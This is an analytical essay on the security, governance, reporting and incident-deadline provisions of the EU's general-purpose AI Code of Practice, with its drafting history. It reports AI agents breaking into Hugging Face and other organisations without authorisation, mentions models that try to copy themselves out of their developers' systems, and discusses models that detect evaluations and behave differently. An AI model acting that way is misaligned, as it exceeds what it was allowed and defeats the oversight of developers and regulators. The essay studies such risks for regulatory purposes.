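If a company judges a risk unacceptable under Commitment 4, it must reduce the risk before it goes ahead. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which limit what a model will do for the people who use it. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which stop anyone from stealing or leaking the model and running it without safeguards. The company chooses its own safety mitigations, but for security the chapter sets 25 objectives and names a way to achieve each one.

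### Safeguards on the model's behaviour

Commitment 5 has a single measure, 5.1, which lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples. Companies already use some of these, such as filtering requests and training models to refuse certain ones. But techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" are still largely a research goal for the biggest models, so the list couldn't be compulsory as it stands.

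The company must take into account how it releases the model when it chooses safeguards. Suppose a company fears that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it can check every request and close suspicious accounts. If it publishes the model's parameters (the numbers the model learned in training, also called weights), anyone can run a copy without those checks and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company would then need to build protection into the model, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, or it could keep the parameters private at first.

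The safety chapter is more exact about testing safeguards than about choosing them. Under Appendix 3.3, companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to test whether safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. Companies must describe every safeguard and its limitations in the Model Report. They must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model at its full abilities, which lets the AI Office see how much depends on the safeguards.

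However, Commitment 5 doesn't specify how skilled or determined an attacker the safeguards must withstand, so a company could call them "sufficiently robust" after one tester had failed to trick the model in an afternoon, or after a hundred had failed for a month. Commitment 6 does specify this for security.

### Which attackers the company must plan for

Under Measure 6.1, each company writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its security must stop. These must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

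The goal must also cover insider threats, such as disgruntled employees, industrial spies and senior managers. The definition also includes accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

The description of the ten professionals comes almost word for word from RAND, the research organisation that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause pledge. In a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five categories, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint. Only the first three are certain to fall within the Security Goal:

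| RAND's category | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Must the Security Goal cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Yes |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Yes |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Yes |
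| 4. Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | If the company expects it |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | If the company expects it |

Measure 6.1 requires the company to include "other expected threat actors", taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. It doesn't mention states, but a company with one of the world's best hacking models would struggle to argue that no government wants to steal it, especially since RAND estimates that the most capable states can run category 4 operations more than 100 times a year.

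However, a company has a reason to leave states out of its Security Goal. Measure 6.2 requires it to meet that goal, and RAND concluded that companies could not yet protect their models from the most capable states. A company that names those states may therefore be committing itself to something impossible, which it can avoid by claiming not to expect attacks from them. The AI Office can challenge that claim, because the Model Report must describe the Security Goal. The company must still judge whether the risk from theft is acceptable.

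This may get easier as security standards improve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of requirements for withstanding category 5 attackers.

The Code also doesn't define what counts as meeting the goal. RAND's third security level describes a system that can "likely" stop category 3 attackers, so some may still succeed, and the Code doesn't specify how often attackers may succeed. A company could test itself by hiring ten professionals to attack it for several months, but the Code requires only "frequent" attack exercises "as appropriate".

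### The 25 objectives

Appendix 4 divides its objectives into five groups: general security, protection of the parameters, control of the software that can reach them, insider threats, and checks that the security works. It pairs each objective with one or more steps, which vary in how much they leave open:

| Objective | Listed step | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised access to parameters in storage or transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a dedicated chip | When encryption is "appropriate" |
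| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Authorise only the people and programs that need access, and check at least every six months | Who needs access |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Run the model in isolated environments | How strong the isolation is |
| Reduce the risk from portable devices | Policies on removable media | What the policies contain |
| Check the protections against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff | What the tests involve and how often they happen |

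The 256 bits and the six months are the only numerical minimums in the appendix. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for a thief to try them all. But the company must decrypt the parameters to run the model, and a thief who reaches them then doesn't need the key, so separate objectives cover parameters in use.

The step on removable media is far looser. Read literally, it would be satisfied by a policy that let everyone use USB sticks. That policy would fail the objective, however, because it would do nothing to reduce the risk. Without the objectives, some of the vaguer steps would therefore have no force.

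Taking every listed step may not be enough either. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate security to meet the Security Goal, "including" the steps in Appendix 4, so those steps are a minimum. RAND's benchmark for stopping category 3 attackers contains several protections that Appendix 4 doesn't mention, such as securing the company's suppliers, setting up decoy systems to detect intruders and having two independent layers of security. A company that ignored its suppliers could meet all 25 objectives and still have its model stolen by category 3 attackers.

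In other places the appendix goes further than RAND at that level. It lists staff integrity tests and confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware so that other software on the machine can't read it. RAND recommends both only against category 4 attackers. Confidential computing is one of five steps that the drafters qualified with "as appropriate", so a company can argue that the step isn't needed yet. Companies may also introduce the required protections in stages as a model becomes more capable.

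The chapter requires less outside checking of security than of safety. Outside evaluators must normally test a model for each systemic risk, and those tests must cover its safeguards. For security, the appendix calls for outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company decides. In a study of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND treats verifying compliance as separate from the requirements. Commitment 6, which covers security, has detailed requirements but relies largely on the company to verify its own compliance.

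### Replacing a listed step

A signatory may deviate from any of the listed steps, for example because of how it is organised or how its systems work. It must then use a substitute that achieves the same objective, and explain in its Model Report how the substitute does so.

One objective is to prevent unnecessary access through software. A company that follows the listed step might authorise 60 researchers and four programs, require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and check the list every January and July. If a researcher moved to marketing in February, she could keep her access until July unless someone noticed sooner, even though the company had done what the appendix recommends.

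A competitor might give nobody permanent access. A researcher would request access for a particular task, a colleague would approve it, and the permission would expire after eight hours. Programs would get temporary permissions the same way. The competitor would depart from the listed step, because it would have no standing list of permissions to check every six months. But a researcher who changed jobs would lose her access within eight hours, which serves the objective better than a six-month check. The competitor could justify the departure in a few paragraphs.

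The rule is harder to apply to weaker substitutes. Suppose a small company checks its access list once a year, arguing that its staff rarely change jobs. Yearly checks don't fully "prevent" unnecessary access, but neither do checks every six months. The company must compare its substitute with the objective, but the chapter doesn't explicitly require it to work as well as the listed step. The AI Office would probably still use the listed step as a yardstick, since nothing else in the appendix indicates how much protection is enough.

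Eight of the 25 objectives require only the "reduction" of a risk, which almost any substitute achieves at least slightly. The Security Goal limits how far companies can exploit this, because their protections together must still stop the ten professionals.

Ofcom's alternative measures also let a company replace a recommended step if it explains itself in writing, but the details differ:

| | Appendix 4 | Ofcom's codes |
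|---|---|---|
| Who should take the step | Every signatory, unless the model is exempt | Services that meet the measure's tests of size and risk |
| What a substitute must achieve | The objective paired with the step | The legal duty behind the measure |
| Where the explanation goes | To the AI Office, in the Model Report | Into a record that the service keeps |
| Other interests the company must consider | The deviation rule names none | Users' freedom of expression and privacy |
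| Effect of taking every listed step | The company must still meet its Security Goal | Ofcom must treat the service as meeting the duty |

A signatory that substitutes its own safeguard has a clearer target than a service that departs from Ofcom's codes. The index of those codes links hash matching for child abuse images to sections 10(2) and (3) of the Online Safety Act, which require "proportionate" steps, so a service that prefers another method must show that it satisfies those broad duties. Had Ofcom followed the model of Appendix 4, it would have paired hash matching with a narrower objective, such as detecting known abuse images before users see them.

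A signatory also loses less by deviating than a UK service does. A UK service that uses an alternative gives up the safe harbour for that duty and must rely on Ofcom agreeing with its reasoning. The chapter offers signatories no equivalent protection. The Georgetown research centre CSET wrote in July 2025 that following the Code brings a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, but the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A recital also encourages alternatives, with signatories recognising that methods that are more efficient and at least as safe or secure deserve consideration for wider use.

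However, a signatory that deviates has to send its explanation to the AI Office with the rest of the Model Report, whereas a UK service can keep its explanation on file until Ofcom asks for it. So the EU arrangement makes it easier to choose a substitute, but it also makes the regulator more likely to read the reasons.

### Models that are exempt

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model when a better one is free. For the same reason, the duties end once the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

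The chapter doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose a company's model is worse than a downloadable one at mathematics and coding but better at biology. The company might call its model inferior overall, though someone planning a biological attack would rather steal it than download the other. A recital requires companies to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the better reading is that the model must be inferior in every capability that matters for such a risk. Under the glossary, the comparison is between single versions, so a company would have to compare a test version without safeguards separately.

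The security exemption also lacks the safeguards required by the exception for similarly safe models, such as a safety margin and a justification in the Model Report. The AI Office would see the company's reasoning only if it asked for the company's records.

The exemption also depends on what other developers do. If another developer, even one that has never signed the Code, publishes a very capable model, a signatory's older models could fall outside Commitment 6 the same day. This makes sense as far as misuse is concerned, but the theft of a weaker model can still do some harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it, which a rival could use to build a stronger model.

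### Why security has a list and safety doesn't

The obvious explanation is that computer security is the more mature field. RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them, so security experts know what they need to prevent. Much of the general security measures in Appendix 4 are also ordinary good practice. RAND puts multi-factor authentication at its lowest security level and separating guest networks at the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading AI developers may already take the measures at the lower levels.

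The drafters also had existing material to work from. Companies must explain in their Model Reports how far their security matches international standards or guidance such as RAND's report. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer of the security firm HackerOne write that the firm urged the drafters to include proven practices such as red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Appendix 4 includes it.

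Maturity doesn't explain everything, however, because RAND notes that general cybersecurity frameworks have been moving away from predefined levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND preferred more specific recommendations because organisations left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough. Those differences matter when a failure would harm the rest of society, and this reasoning applies to safety as well as security.

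RAND also warned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs, and said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The drafters still included a similar list in the Code, and used the deviation rule to keep it flexible.

Some of the listed security steps aren't mature either. RAND recommends confidential computing only "when available", and isolating a model so that it can't copy itself out is a much newer problem than physically securing a data centre. And some safety methods, such as filters for requests about biological weapons, are well established. The drafters could have set an objective of preventing detailed help with such weapons and listed filters as the step for meeting it. A company that publishes its model's parameters, and so can't rely on filters, could have used the deviation rule to offer a substitute.

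This would have made companies without filters explain why, but it wouldn't have settled how well a filter must work. It also wouldn't have helped with loss of control, where safeguards are much less developed.

A better explanation is that security is a narrower problem. RAND observes that frameworks for one type of system can be more concrete because those systems have more in common. Every company securing a model must protect large parameter files from similar thieves, so one list of security measures can suit them all. Safeguards on a model's behaviour must address at least four different risks, and which safeguards work depends on how the company releases the model.

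A company also can't recall a stolen copy of its model, whereas it can repair a safeguard that users have found a way round if the model runs on its own servers. This is a good reason to be stricter in advance about theft, but the same reason applies just as much to the safeguards on a model that the company publishes for download.

None of this explains why Commitment 5 doesn't set a minimum level of attack that safeguards must withstand. The drafters could have required them to withstand, for instance, ten skilled people trying for several weeks, and still let each company choose its safeguards. The outside evaluators who already test the model could check whether it met the standard. The standard would have to be demanding, because ten testers couldn't represent the millions of people who might attack a popular model, and a trick that one person finds can spread online within hours. But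 it would make companies' claims of robustness comparable.

The AI Office could define such an attacker in guidance. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Office to keep supplementing the Code as the technology develops. They also proposed reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. These reviews would be an opportunity to update the technologies named in Appendix 4.

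## Assigning responsibility, reporting to the AI Office and handling incidents

Commitments 7 to 10 mainly concern the company rather than the model. They cover who is responsible for systemic risk, what the company sends the AI Office, and what it does when something goes wrong. They contain most of the chapter's deadlines, which leave little room for interpretation once they start to run. It is often less clear whether a deadline has started, a problem OpenAI faced after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

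### Who answers for the risk

Measure 8.1 requires each signatory to define four responsibilities and divide them among the levels of its organisation, from the board to the operational teams, in whatever way suits its structure. On its own, this would be a set aim. But Samwald and colleagues add a model arrangement, and the measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a company adopts all four parts of it:

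| Responsibility | Arrangement that earns the presumption | Closest measure in Ofcom's code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | The most senior body reviews risk management every year (ICU A1) |
| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or products, and who pass parts of the job down to managers | Written statements of senior managers' responsibilities (ICU A3) |
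| Support and monitoring: helping the owners and checking on them | At least one executive who doesn't run research or products | No close equivalent |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and, as appropriate, outside checks | An independent monitoring and assurance function (ICU A4) |

The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" that many large firms use. Managers are responsible for the risks in their part of the business, a separate risk team supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adapted this model to AI companies more than two years before the Code. In its version, the executives in charge of product development have ultimate responsibility for managing risk, with a "cascading responsibility structure" below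 them. The same phrase appears in Measure 8.1.

The presumption is the closest thing in the chapter to Ofcom's safe harbour, but it protects a company much less because it covers one measure of a voluntary code rather than a legal duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act's own presumption of conformity applies only to harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal, and that none yet exists for general-purpose models.

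Evidence can normally overturn a presumption. If a company appointed a chief risk officer whom nobody consulted, the AI Office could argue that the company had not fulfilled the measure in practice. The arrangement must also be "appropriate" for the model's risks, which could mean that a company with a very dangerous model needs to do more.

On the other hand, the presumption is easier to earn than Ofcom's safe harbour, which applies to whole duties rather than single measures. A service that follows all the governance measures but ignores those on content moderation gets no protection for its main safety duties, whereas a signatory can earn the presumption for Measure 8.1 even if it tests its models badly.

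Ofcom asks for less structure. Every service should name one person who must explain and justify its handling of illegal content to its most senior governance body (ICU A2). Large or multi-risk services should write down the responsibilities of each senior manager who makes decisions about illegal content risks (A3). Only services that are both large and multi-risk need a function that independently checks whether their safeguards still work (A4), and an existing internal audit team can do this.

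None of these measures requires an executive who is separate from the business side, and that separation is probably the most valuable part of the Code's arrangement. The head of research at an AI company has a strong interest in releasing the next model, and so shouldn't be the only executive judging its risks. But A2 has the advantage of naming a responsible person. Measure 8.1 spreads responsibility over committees and executives, so a company could adopt the whole arrangement without making any one person answer for the result.

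The other two measures in Commitment 8 are looser. Under Measure 8.2, management must oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven example indicators, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Another indicator is that the company doesn't retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The chapter firmly forbids retaliation only against outside evaluators who follow the rules, so employees must rely on the EU's separate whistleblower law, which the chapter leaves intact.

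### The study of Commitment 8

Even the model arrangement leaves questions open. A company could give the monitoring role to a vice-president for safety who sits on the executive board but reports to the head of research. This would meet the condition as written because she doesn't run research herself, even though the head of research decides her pay and promotion.

The European Commission's study of Commitment 8, which the EU Publications Office issued on 28 October 2026, offers a way to approach such cases. It covers how to interpret the commitment and what providers should do first. Its legal analysis uses the common methods of examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile* (courts should read a rule so that it has a practical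 effect).

For the vice-president, these methods lead to different answers. The ordinary meaning allows the arrangement, but the surrounding text counts against it, because Measure 8.3 treats sufficient independence for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. The purpose also counts against it, since her job is to challenge the people who run research, and one of them is her boss.

The study also compares the three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations, including implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A company that follows the checklist has fewer decisions to make than one that has only the Code. The recommendations don't bind signatories, but a company that departs from them should expect the AI Office to ask why. So far the Commission doesn't appear to have published a similar study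 of any other commitment, though several, such as Commitment 4, leave companies with harder choices.

Interpretation can also loosen the text. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories in July 2026. These clauses cover cases in which a company might push ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, which implies that they are sometimes permissible.

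### The Model Report

Commitment 7 fixes the contents of the Model Report in more detail than any other document in the chapter. The report must include:

- **The model.** A description of its design, training, abilities, tendencies and uses, and of how the company intends it to behave, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything).
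- **The decision.** A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- **The evidence.** The results of the risk analysis and of all relevant evaluations, the safeguards and their limits, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.
- **Outside views.** Any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for having had no external evaluators.
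- **Wider changes.** Anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape, such as reasoning that people find harder to read.

The conditions under which the justification would fail are particularly useful to a regulator. If a company writes that its reasoning depends on nobody bypassing a certain filter, and somebody does, the AI Office can cite that statement to show that the justification no longer holds.

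The Code sets a fixed minimum of five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but five can be too few to reveal a problem. If a model recognises that it is being tested, and adjusts its behaviour, in 10% of an evaluation's runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one such run is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", but it may have no reason to if the first five look normal. The company must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but it can do so only if it has noticed the run.

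The company must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The chapter sets no earlier deadline, so the report may arrive on the day of release. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape, but need not include the full test results. Had OpenAI used this option for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, the AI Office might not have seen the evidence behind the company's reasons until 24 September.

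Companies must then keep the report up to date. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send a new version at least every six months, unless:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last version,
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or
- the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

This six-month rule may seldom matter for the leading companies. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months, so it may no longer be among OpenAI's most capable models after six. The more important rule is probably that a company must provide an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. If the cause is the company's own change to the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For other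 causes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them, then five business days to send the confirmed update.

Commitment 10 requires records beyond the Model Report, such as detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and of how it fits into the company's products. The company must keep them for at least ten years after release and provide them on request. Publication is much less certain, because the company is the first to judge whether public summaries of its Framework and Model Reports are necessary.

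### Deadlines for incidents

Commitment 9 turns the AI Act's "without undue delay" into a number of days, which depends on what happened:

| The model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
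| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. The initial report must cover what happened and when, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. Until it resolves the incident, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports.

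Only the number of days a company has to report an incident is completely fixed. The count starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that didn't look for incidents would rarely be late. Measure 9.1 partly addresses this by requiring companies to review sources such as police and media reports and to tell users and other businesses how to report problems. The company also decides whether an incident is "serious". A recital meant to make companies less reluctant to report states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

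The five-day limit has a legal weakness. The chapter's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack also caused one of the listed harms.

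### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents had done it. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of cyber abilities, and the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

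If the Code's table applies, this incident counts as a cyberattack, and OpenAI had five days to send the AI Office an initial report. OpenAI knew that its models were involved by 21 July at the latest, so the report would have been due by 26 July, or sooner if OpenAI knew earlier.

Whether the rules cover a model under internal test depends on the model, and Sol is the easier case. The glossary's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the version OpenAI was testing counts as the same model as the one it sold. If Sol was on the EU market, its involvement is enough to bring the incident within Commitment 9.

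The unreleased model is a harder case. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which a recital extends to development before release. But if Papadatos is right that the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market, the Commission couldn't fine OpenAI over the unreleased one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Act's coverage of models that escape a test environment as an open question. A future break-in involving only unreleased models would test that coverage.

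The company could also deny that the incident was serious under the Act. Arnold and Llerena describe limited monetary harm and no physical injury, which makes "serious harm to property" debatable. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) nevertheless argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. The drafters clearly wanted attacks like this one reported, since they gave cyberattacks a shorter deadline than deaths. California's SB 53 is narrower. Arnold and Llerena find that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and that the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, arguably didn't fit the facts.

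*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Herbosch also writes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. If so, OpenAI probably met the five-day limit, unless it had known for longer. Public accounts don't establish whether it filed a formal report with the contents Commitment 9 requires. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, describes the documents as voluntary disclosures that the AI Office found insufficient before it sent its requests for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the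 Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

OpenAI handled two other incidents differently. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds the event hard to fit into the Act's definition and adds that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. The longest reporting deadline in Commitment 9 is 15 days, but the Commission didn't disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which notes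 that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Signatories must also update a Model Report if a serious incident or near miss has materially undermined their reasons for accepting a model's risks. The glossary defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. So even if the break-in at Hugging Face fell short of a serious incident, OpenAI had to consider whether its reasons for accepting Sol's risks still held. If they didn't, it had to send the AI Office a revised report, with no deadline for preparing it beyond "a reasonable amount of time".

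## How the drafting settled what to specify

The safety chapter's mix of exact deadlines and open standards took shape over three public drafts, which the chairs and vice-chairs released in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The second draft was in many ways the most prescriptive, with numerical targets for how much work companies should put into testing. The drafters later removed those targets but made some other duties stricter.

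The drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. For most changes, the public record shows who asked for what and what happened next, but not the drafters' reasons. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, because it includes notes explaining the main changes.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
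|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six | Five, with longer definitions | Four, plus a search for others |
| Security | Example safeguards, no named attacker | A named class of attacker and 26 listed steps | The same class of attacker as a minimum, and 25 objectives with replaceable steps |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if one of two conditions applies | For every systemic risk, with two exceptions |
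| Assessment of the Framework | Every year | At least every six months | Every year, or sooner if there are signs of trouble |
| Report on each model | Before release | By release | By release, with up to 15 more business days in some cases |

### The list of risks

The first draft had six compulsory risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In the second, automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight", which left five. The definitions also became more exact. Cyber offence, for example, had covered any risk related to finding or exploiting software flaws, but now covered only risks from capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The third draft dropped discrimination from the compulsory list, leaving the four risks in the final text.

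The list therefore became shorter and more specific, and critics objected to it for different reasons. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, complained that the first draft heavily favoured catastrophic risks. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, and feared that companies would neglect more concrete harms. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the third draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". Hugging Face (2025) criticised two of the remaining risk categories.

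Microsoft wanted to remove harmful manipulation as well. In its April 2025 *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that manipulation depends largely on the product built around a model, so it is hard to measure in the model itself. Microsoft also pointed out that the AI Act already bans certain manipulative techniques.

The drafters kept manipulation, which Microsoft opposed, and left out discrimination, which the seven members wanted included. As a concession to the members, the final text requires a company to include risks to fundamental rights in its search, but lets the company decide whether any of them is systemic.

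The break-in at Hugging Face undermined CDT's doubts about cyber offence. CDT's other concern, that companies would neglect less dramatic harms, is still valid, and the final list does little to address it.

### Security and the "overly prescriptive" complaint

In the first draft, the drafters did not specify which attackers companies should defend against, and they asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply. A month later, they proposed requiring companies to withstand well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, in line with RAND's third security level, and to take 26 listed steps as a minimum. They said respondents had asked for more concrete mitigations and that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

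Some of that feedback appears in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register. The paper has no company's name on it, but the register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists it as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Microsoft called the security measures "overly prescriptive", including those for protecting stored model weights. It asked for measures based on risk and outcomes that would leave the details to technical standards where feasible.

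Microsoft got part of what it wanted. The final text still has a detailed list, but companies can replace its steps under the deviation rule, which the second draft's security commitment lacked. The second draft also required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, which a company now needs only if its own expertise falls short. The drafters tightened one requirement, changing how often companies must audit access to the model's parameters from "on a regular basis" to at least every six months.

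The drafters treated safeguards on a model's behaviour differently from security measures from the start. The second draft only encouraged companies to consider six kinds of safeguard. In a note, the drafters explained that the field had few solutions known to work, and that a fixed set could become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". So safety has no list like the one for security at least partly because its field was less mature. In the same note, the drafters described an "outcome-based approach" as probably the most effective for safeguards, which is close to what Microsoft later requested for security.

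### Outside evaluators

The first draft called for "sufficient" independent testing before release but did not define the term. According to the drafters' notes, some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Companies worried that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the measure could turn into a system of pre-approval.

The second draft's requirement for outside assessment was more specific but easier to avoid. A company could skip outside assessment of a risk if it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. A company with a strong internal team could therefore have avoided outside assessment by pointing to a competitor's similar model, even if nobody had examined that model closely.

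This changed in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the drafters had "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Industry bodies took the opposite view, and some called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In April, Microsoft asked the drafters to make them optional. It argued that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, that few experts could do the work, and that nobody had yet established criteria for judging whether outside tests were valid.

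The final text makes outside evaluation the norm for every systemic risk. A good internal team no longer exempts a company from it, and any model the company uses for comparison must itself count as safe. These changes made the text more specific and more demanding, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted. The rules for research after release also became stricter. A proposed target in the second draft let evaluators publish their findings after a 60-day notification period, whereas a company can now normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks.

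### How often to report

The first draft required an annual assessment of the Framework, and the second at least one every six months. Microsoft objected that this was "not risk-based" and would take engineers and researchers away from safety work. The final text returned to a yearly assessment, with earlier ones if something goes wrong. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy five times between February and July 2026, so a yearly assessment could miss several versions of such a document, though signatories must also explain each update to their Framework when they make it.

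In a change that favoured industry, the second draft moved the deadline for reporting on a model from before the decision to release to the time of release. The drafters explained that companies feared an earlier deadline might imply that they needed approval.

The second draft also dropped a rule that a company must send the AI Office the same report it used for its own decision. Respondents had warned that the rule would be onerous, and that legal departments might make staff get approval before researching risks. That concern is reasonable, because employees may write less frankly when they know a regulator will read their work. Without the rule, however, the AI Office receives a document written for it, and must ask for internal records to find out whether managers saw something different.

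Over the course of the drafting, the public lost more access to company documents than the AI Office did. The first draft had companies publish their Frameworks and reports, with redactions for safety or commercial reasons. The final text has them publish only summaries, and only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Hugging Face complained in March 2025 that the third draft reduced transparency overall, while twelve European digital associations considered its reporting duties still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

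By contrast, the incident reporting rules became more specific. The second draft repeated the AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" and said only that the meaning depended on factors such as the seriousness of the incident. The final text replaces this with deadlines of two to 15 days.

### From 16 commitments to ten

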